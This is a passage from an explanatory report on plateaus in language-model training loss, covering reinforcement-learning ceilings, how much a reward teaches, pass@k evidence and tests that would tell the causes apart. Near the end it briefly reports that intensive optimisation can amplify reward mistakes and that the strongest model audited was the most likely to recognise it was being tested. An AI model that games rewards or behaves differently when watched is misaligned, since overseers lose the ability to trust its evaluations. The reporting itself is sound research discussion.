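| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 8,000 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 32,000 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 128,000 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

A developer who stopped at 8,000 hours would choose the second recipe and miss the best one. Khatri and colleagues found real cases in which a method that looked better in short runs had a lower ceiling.

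When C is far above C_mid, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B), a power law like the one the reducible loss follows in pretraining, but with a far larger exponent. B was about 2 for the best recipe in one set of runs, so ten times the compute would remove 99% of the remaining gap, compared with 30% under the Chinchilla formula. Reinforcement learning with a fixed model and fixed problems therefore improves quickly and then levels off near its ceiling.

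The curve predicted long runs well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and the pass rate stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000 hours. They had chosen the recipe for that run by changing one part of the training at a time in shorter runs. Once the recipe was complete, they also tested it with longer answers, larger batches and a larger base model. The table shows what moved the ceiling:

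| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different formula for weighting each token's update | Much higher ceiling |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| A much larger base model | Much higher ceiling |
| Writing new answers continuously while training runs | Much faster, similar ceiling |
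| Other ways of normalising the rewards | Little difference |

In the first row, too, the training set-up lowered the plateau. The software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model rounded numbers slightly differently, and this difference alone lowered the estimated final pass rate by 0.09.

However, the division between ceiling and speed isn't clean. In a separate test, dropping problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling, although the paper's summary lists this kind of selection among the changes that mainly affect speed. When Khatri and colleagues started from their complete recipe and undid one choice at a time, including the arithmetic, the ceiling hardly moved, apparently because one good choice can make up for the lack of another.

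Early results may not even show whether there is a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fitted its scores almost perfectly. When they continued training to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Scores can't follow the straight line forever, since no pass rate exceeds 100%, but a developer may not see them level off until late in the run.

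Each ceiling applies to one base model and one set of problems. The larger base model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so better pretraining can raise the ceiling. New problems might raise it too, but Khatri and colleagues left the effect of the amount of training data to future work.

### How much a reward can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord calculated how little information reinforcement learning gives a model. In pretraining, every token gives the model new information. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most tokens are fairly predictable from the context, so Ord estimates about 3 bits of information per token for most of the run.

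In reinforcement learning, the model may write a long chain of reasoning and then learn only whether the answer was right. This result provides at most 1 bit of information, when the model succeeds half the time. A 10% success rate gives 0.47 bits per attempt, and a 1% rate gives 0.08. With 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt, which gives at most 0.000001 bits per token, about one three-millionth of the figure for pretraining. He quotes the writer Steve Newman, who points out that training on month-long projects would yield one bit per month.

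The comparison overstates what pretraining teaches. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 nats per token is 2.8 bits, close to Ord's figure, but under the original fit 2.4 of those bits come from the unpredictability of the text, leaving only about 0.36 bits per token that better prediction could remove. With that figure, the gap for 10,000-token attempts falls from a factor of 30,000 to about 3,600, which is still very large.

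Ord gives several reasons for caution. His numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less in either kind of training. Developers can give credit for partial success, which provides more than one bit per attempt. And a bit about whether a solution worked may be far more useful than a bit about the wording of a careless online comment.

A further reply is that reinforcement learning may not need much information. If a base model can already approach a problem in 1,000 ways, identifying the best one takes only about 10 bits. Learning a new field would take far more. Low information per token therefore limits reinforcement learning seriously if it has to build abilities from nothing, but only mildly if it mostly selects among abilities built in pretraining.

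Ord expects the main drawback to be a loss of breadth. Pretraining improves a model on thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, whereas reinforcement learning can greatly improve it in the areas its developers choose. He points to DeepMind's game-playing systems, which became far better than people at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Results from Cheng and colleagues partly support him. Training on mathematics improved mathematics in both their Qwen and Gemma models, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

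### New abilities or better use of old ones?

OpenAI's post describes reinforcement learning as a way to elicit abilities that the base model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

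Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first problem 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several model families, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had many. The base models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new ways of reasoning.

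Mingjie Liu and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *ProRL* (2025) by continuing reinforcement learning for much longer, about 2,000 steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model.

The other objection is that allowing many attempts rewards lucky guesses. On the AIME, an American school competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times on a problem would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. Cheng and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues, in work published in 2026, showed that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change the comparison.

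Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in October 2026. Most often, reinforcement learning raised the score with one attempt and lowered it with 1,024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, it raised both scores, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics training problems reversed the direction of the change on one programming test.

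They also compared the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. After reinforcement learning, the model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16. The base model may still be able to use those strategies, because one that it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

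Cheng and colleagues prove that making rare strategies more common can be enough to raise pass@k, and that suppressing them can be enough to lower it. A higher score with many attempts therefore doesn't prove that training created a new strategy. But their proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning sometimes adds one.

There may be no strict line between new and old abilities, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero. The practical difference is whether the model ever succeeds during training, since it learns nothing if every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

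Suppose a problem has two parts, and the base model solves each part once in 1,000 attempts. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 16 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If it practises each part separately, 16 attempts at one part include a success about 1.6% of the time, which is enough to start learning. Once it solves each part half the time, it solves the whole problem a quarter of the time. For a user this ability is new, even though training arguably only strengthened what the base model could already do.

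A better base model would make that first success more common. If it solved each part once in 100 attempts, 16 attempts would include a success about 15% of the time. If the base model stopped improving, developers would have to find easier versions of hard problems or get solutions elsewhere. Developers of weaker models can get solutions from a stronger model through distillation, but the developer of the strongest model has no better model to copy.

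## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

A flat loss curve looks much the same whatever caused it. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of training at a time and see whether the loss starts to fall again. The table shows what each explanation predicts for five such changes, assuming it is the only cause. The last column shows which tokens should account for the remaining loss.

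| Cause of the plateau | New architecture | New objective | Larger batch or masked tokens | Fresh data | Retuning | Tokens with the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy floor | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change | Those with several real possibilities |
| Architecture | Falls | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | Those that need something the network can't compute or reach |
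| Objective | Little change | Falls | Little change | Little change, or a late fall | Little change | Those that need foresight |
| Gradient noise | Little change | Uncertain | Falls | Falls slowly | Falls | Rare but learnable ones |
| Data shortage | May fall a little | May fall | No change | Falls | Falls partly | Rare names and facts |
| Badly tuned recipe | Uncertain | Uncertain | May fall | Little change | Falls | All kinds |

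"Falls" refers to next-token loss on the same unseen text, with the same tokenizer and context window. Each run also needs its own tuning, or a comparison of two architectures may only show which one suited the training settings better. Barkeshli and colleagues account for this by defining loss as the lowest value they find for a given model size and dataset across a range of training settings.

### Why the predictions differ

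A new architecture can't lower the loss at the entropy floor, because the old network already gives the true probabilities. It helps if the old network couldn't represent or learn some pattern, as when transformers replaced LSTMs. A faulty objective would hold back both networks, and Mamba and transformers both failed the path-star task. Gradient noise comes largely from the text, so changing the architecture would probably do little to reduce it. When data is scarce, a network that learns more from each token might lower the loss a little. If the old network's training recipe was bad, careful tuning of the new one could lower the loss for reasons unrelated to its architecture.

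Changing the training objective helps if next-token training has steered the network away from a solution it could represent. It doesn't change the entropy of the text or let the network represent patterns it couldn't before. If noisy gradients cause the plateau, the result depends on the new objective, because predicting distant tokens adds noise while giving random tokens less weight removes it. If scarce data is the cause, an objective such as diffusion may get more out of repeated text. If the cause is a bad training recipe, the result is uncertain, because a new objective usually comes with new settings. To compare models trained on different objectives by a common score, a researcher could give them all the same short final stage of next-token training.

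Larger batches and masking lower the loss if noise was hiding a useful signal. They don't help at the entropy floor, where there is no signal left to find. Cleaner gradients also don't let a network represent new patterns, remove a shortcut that the objective rewards, or add information to a small dataset. A larger batch may fix a recipe whose only fault was too small a batch, which makes noise and bad tuning hard to separate. After masking, the fair comparison is the loss on the tokens that stayed in training, because the model had no reason to learn the others.

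Fresh data means new text from the same sources instead of more passes over the old text. It directly relieves a data shortage, but it doesn't make the text more predictable or let a network learn something it can't represent. If the objective is faulty, the loss may stay flat for a long time and then drop, as it did in one version of the path-star task, so a short test could miss the effect. Noise averages out slowly as the model sees more tokens. With bad settings, the model usually learns as inefficiently from new text as it did from the old.

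A developer can also check for a data shortage without buying any text. Barkeshli and colleagues fit a separate curve of loss against model size for each amount of data, each with its own constant, the loss at which the curve levels off. If the constant keeps falling as the dataset grows, part of the apparent floor comes from the data shortage.

Retuning should bring a badly tuned model back to its predicted loss. It also helps if the cause is noise, because a lower learning rate averages over more tokens. It partly helps with a shortage of text, because stronger regularisation makes repeated text more useful. It does not help at the entropy floor, and it should give at most a small, one-time gain if the architecture or objective is causing the plateau.

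Splitting the loss by token type and position could help tell the explanations apart without another training run. At the entropy floor, the only loss left is where the text has several plausible continuations. If the architecture is the limit, the loss might stop improving after a certain distance into the text, while a network with a different architecture keeps improving. A faulty objective could leave a high loss on the first step of a plan and almost none on the steps that follow. Noise mainly raises the loss on tokens that are learnable but too rare to stand out. With a data shortage, rare names and facts have a high loss in new text but a low one in the training text. Bad settings tend to raise the loss everywhere.

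### A hypothetical plateau

Suppose a developer trains four transformers, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Relative compute | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.92 | 2.00 |

The largest model's loss is 0.08 nats above the prediction, while repeated runs differ by only about 0.005. The developer had run short of text and trained the two largest models on several passes through the same corpus, so a data shortage is an obvious possible explanation. The developer then makes three changes to the largest run, keeping each one when adding the next.

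| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 |
| Retune the settings and use a batch four times as large | 1.99 |
| Replace the repeated text with fresh text | 1.98 |
| Use a different architecture | 1.93 |

Retuning and the larger batch recover only 0.01 of the missing 0.08 nats, so neither bad settings nor gradient noise is the main cause. Fresh text recovers another 0.01, so the shortage of text was real but minor. The new architecture then brings the loss to within 0.01 of the prediction, which makes the old architecture the main cause. The old model wasn't at the entropy floor, because another model did better on the same text with the same context, and the objective can't have been the main obstacle, since it never changed.

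Splitting the loss by token position could show what was wrong with the old design. If the old model's predictions stopped improving after the 2,000th token of a passage and the new model's kept improving up to the 50,000th, the old design was probably failing to use distant text.

If the new architecture had also stalled at 1.98, the diagnosis would be much less certain, because the cause could be the entropy floor, the objective, or a weakness that both architectures share. Lowering the loss to 1.93 with a new objective would show that 1.98 was above the floor and that the old objective was the cause. However many new objectives failed, the loss could still be above the floor. Pooling the predictions of several models takes less compute and could also show that a lower loss is possible, but it wouldn't identify the cause.

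The developer would probably run these tests at a relative compute of 100. The gap there is already 0.04 nats, eight times the variation between runs, and each test uses a tenth as much compute.

### Languages with a known floor

Researchers can remove the uncertainty about the loss floor by training models on an artificial language. If a known rule sets the probability of every next token, they can calculate the language's entropy and subtract it from the loss.

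The random walks in Barkeshli's experiments work this way. A walk at a point with 13 links is equally likely to follow any of them, so the entropy of the next step is ln 13, or 2.56 nats. The main graph has 8,192 points and 53,292 links, an average of 13 links per point, and the entropy averaged over a long walk is about 2.6 nats. We can therefore calculate, without fitting a curve, that a model with a loss of 2.7 nats could reduce it by only about 0.1 nats more.

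Simply counting which point follows which gives a second benchmark. With D tokens of training data, the expected loss of this method is approximately

E + B/D

where E is the exact entropy and B is a constant that depends on the number of points. If a transformer is above this line, the data already contained enough information for a better prediction, and the fault lies in the network or its training.

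Text generated by a small transformer also has a known loss floor. The generator assigns a probability to each token it writes, so its average loss on a large sample of its own text gives a precise estimate of the text's entropy. If a second transformer of the same design and size trains on this text and levels off above the generator's loss, the architecture can't be the reason, because the generator shows that such a network can represent the right probabilities.

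A researcher could go further and design a language that tests several abilities at once. This invented one mixes four kinds of token in a fixed order:

| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Entropy, nats | Model's loss at its plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among four symbols | 40% | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Copy of a random symbol from 5,000 tokens earlier | 30% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Rare fact from a fixed list | 20% | 0 | 0.01 |
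| Result of a short calculation | 10% | 0 | 0.02 |

The entropy floor is 0.554 nats per token and the model's average loss is 0.708. Almost all of the 0.154 difference comes from the copied symbols, so the model either can't retrieve symbols from far enough back or hasn't learned to. A curve fitted to the average loss would not have shown where the excess loss comes from.

The path-star task is an existing example. The prompt fully determines the answer, so the lowest possible loss is zero, but models that guessed between two arms had a loss of at least 0.693 nats on the first step.

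Such tests can take little compute. Barkeshli and colleagues observed scaling laws on a graph with about 1,000 points in runs of only 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations, so a researcher could try every combination of changes in the table. But an artificial language contains only the difficulties that its designer thought of, so a transformer could reach the floor on all of them and still stall on real text.

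### Why real plateaus resist diagnosis

Each row of the table covers a single cause, but causes can combine. Suppose a model can't use distant text and its corpus contains few long documents. A better architecture alone might lower the loss from 2.00 to 1.99 (these numbers are invented), and adding long documents alone might do the same, but both together might lower it to 1.93. A developer who tried one change at a time would dismiss both. Testing every combination of the table's five changes takes 32 runs at each model size.

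*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is the best recent example of crossing two factors. Patel and Han trained models using combinations of open model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ operations. At the largest budget, better data reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better model recipes.

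Their results don't fit neatly into the table, though. A "model recipe" in their experiment includes the architecture, the optimiser, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule, so the factor of 3.7 doesn't separate a better design from better tuning. The newer datasets were also cleaner, while the table's test of fresh data is about quantity. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss because they had changed the training data, and loss on any one text would have favoured models trained on similar text. They acknowledge that the benchmark scores made the results noisier.

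Researchers can't test some objectives, such as diffusion and LeCun's joint-embedding design, separately from the architecture, because these objectives need a different network. If switching to either one ended a plateau, the cause could be the objective, the network or both. Multi-token prediction allows a cleaner test because it adds output layers but leaves the main network unchanged.

Results from small models may not hold at frontier scale. A frontier run of 10²⁶ operations uses ten million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest run. Experiments with short passages could also miss most of the difference between an LSTM and a transformer.

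Even the size of a shortfall depends on the formula that predicted the loss. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula often fits much worse than other methods, including a small neural network trained to predict the loss from model size and data. In the hypothetical example, a prediction error of 0.04 nats would double or remove the gap at a relative compute of 100.

The largest laboratories could do these experiments, but they rarely publish loss against compute. To tell the explanations apart, we need several models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. A chart of loss against compute for all of a company's models wouldn't be enough, because the recipe changes from one model to the next. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks training methods have improved so quickly that a model's total training compute now indicates much less about its ability than its loss does.

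### OpenAI's flat stretch

The table applies only if some input kept growing while the loss stayed flat, and it isn't clear that this was true of OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025. The larger GPT-4.5 did better in the middle of that period, so scaling up the company's methods still improved results.

The later models' lower loss rules out the entropy floor as the explanation for the plateau, unless those models saw much more context. The explanations in the other rows are harder to exclude because OpenAI hasn't said how much it changed the architecture, objective, data or settings before the loss began to fall in 2026, and it may have changed all of them.

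gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research and computing power that had built up in the meantime. The timing is consistent with this, since Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research arriving at once, and the bend in METR's fit is in February. gw estimates that five or six months then passed before GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for one or more larger training runs.

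This explanation seems likely, but it rests on public remarks and on what gw calls common knowledge about OpenAI's difficulties. It also leaves the cause partly open, since a company can fail to scale up because it lacks chips, because large runs become unstable, or because a larger model isn't worth its price. Of these, the table includes only instability, in its last row. The two years of research could have included a better architecture, better data or both.

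Two additional training runs would reveal a lot:

| | GPT-4o's compute | GPT-6.2 Astra's compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's recipe and data | 0.904 | Unpublished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's recipe and data | Unpublished | 0.761 |

If the old training recipe reached a loss of about 0.78 with the newer model's compute, the plateau was mostly due to not using more compute. If it reached only 0.88, the improvement came mainly from changes in method, and the next step would be to find out which ones. OpenAI may well have similar results from its own planning.

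Cotra, Denain and Cunningham also think that additional data would help to interpret the series. For the tests in the table, the most useful figures would be:

- the parameters, training tokens and compute of each base model
- the number of unique tokens, and how often the model saw them
- the tokenizer and context length behind each loss
- the losses of several model sizes trained with one recipe
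- the loss by token type and position, on OpenAI's code and on other text

Most of these figures would reveal trade secrets, but an outside evaluator with access to them could report which explanations they rule out without publishing the figures themselves.

### What each cause would mean for forecasts

A plateau caused by a badly tuned recipe would change forecasts least, because developers know how to look for bad settings and could fix them within months. Progress might then be unusually fast for a while. Larsen and colleagues describe this effect in their analysis of deliberate limits on loss. While a limit holds, companies keep discovering better methods that they can't fully use. If it ends, they can apply them all at once and return to near the earlier trend. An accidental plateau could end the same way, as in gw's account of 2026. A forecaster who had extended OpenAI's flat line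 from 2025 would have been badly wrong within a year.

If gradient noise were the cause, progress would continue but require more data and compute. For example, if noise halved the exponent for data in the Chinchilla formula from 0.28 to 0.14, halving the part of the loss that comes from limited data would take about 140 times as much text, instead of 12 times. Forecasts would depend on how much developers were willing to spend, and on whether they found a way to ignore uninformative tokens without using much compute.

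If the problem is a shortage of data, the important numbers are the supply of useful text and how much a model can learn from each token. Patel and Han's result is encouraging because it suggests that better selection and cleaning of public text saved more compute over six years than all the published improvements to models. It doesn't show how much more can be gained, since developers can remove the worst pages only once.

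A limit in the architecture would make dates much less certain, because nobody knows how long it takes to find a new design. If the chance of finding one were 20% each year, researchers would probably find it within four years, but there would still be an 11% chance that they hadn't after ten. AI systems could shorten the search. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects a possible surge of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, partly because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. He also says AI already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. His forecast is about pretraining methods in general, so it isn't a specific reason to expect a successor to the transformer.

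If the objective were the obstacle, developers would shift effort to other training signals, and next-token loss would become a poor guide to progress. This has partly happened already. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but 机器之心 reports that it scores lower on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, 137 against 149. Forecasters would need to track the results of reinforcement learning directly, and these may improve quickly in some subjects and hardly at all in others.

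Heavier reinforcement learning may make models less safe. Kaplan notes that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and that intensive optimisation can amplify a reward mistake in any one of them. He also compared four models that had the same post-training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits fell as the base models became larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested.

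A model that reached the entropy floor would gain nothing more from training to predict that text with that amount of context. It might still learn a lot from other text, or from the same text with more relevant information in the context window. Post-training could also keep improving its abilities. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build more capable systems even if the loss never fell further.
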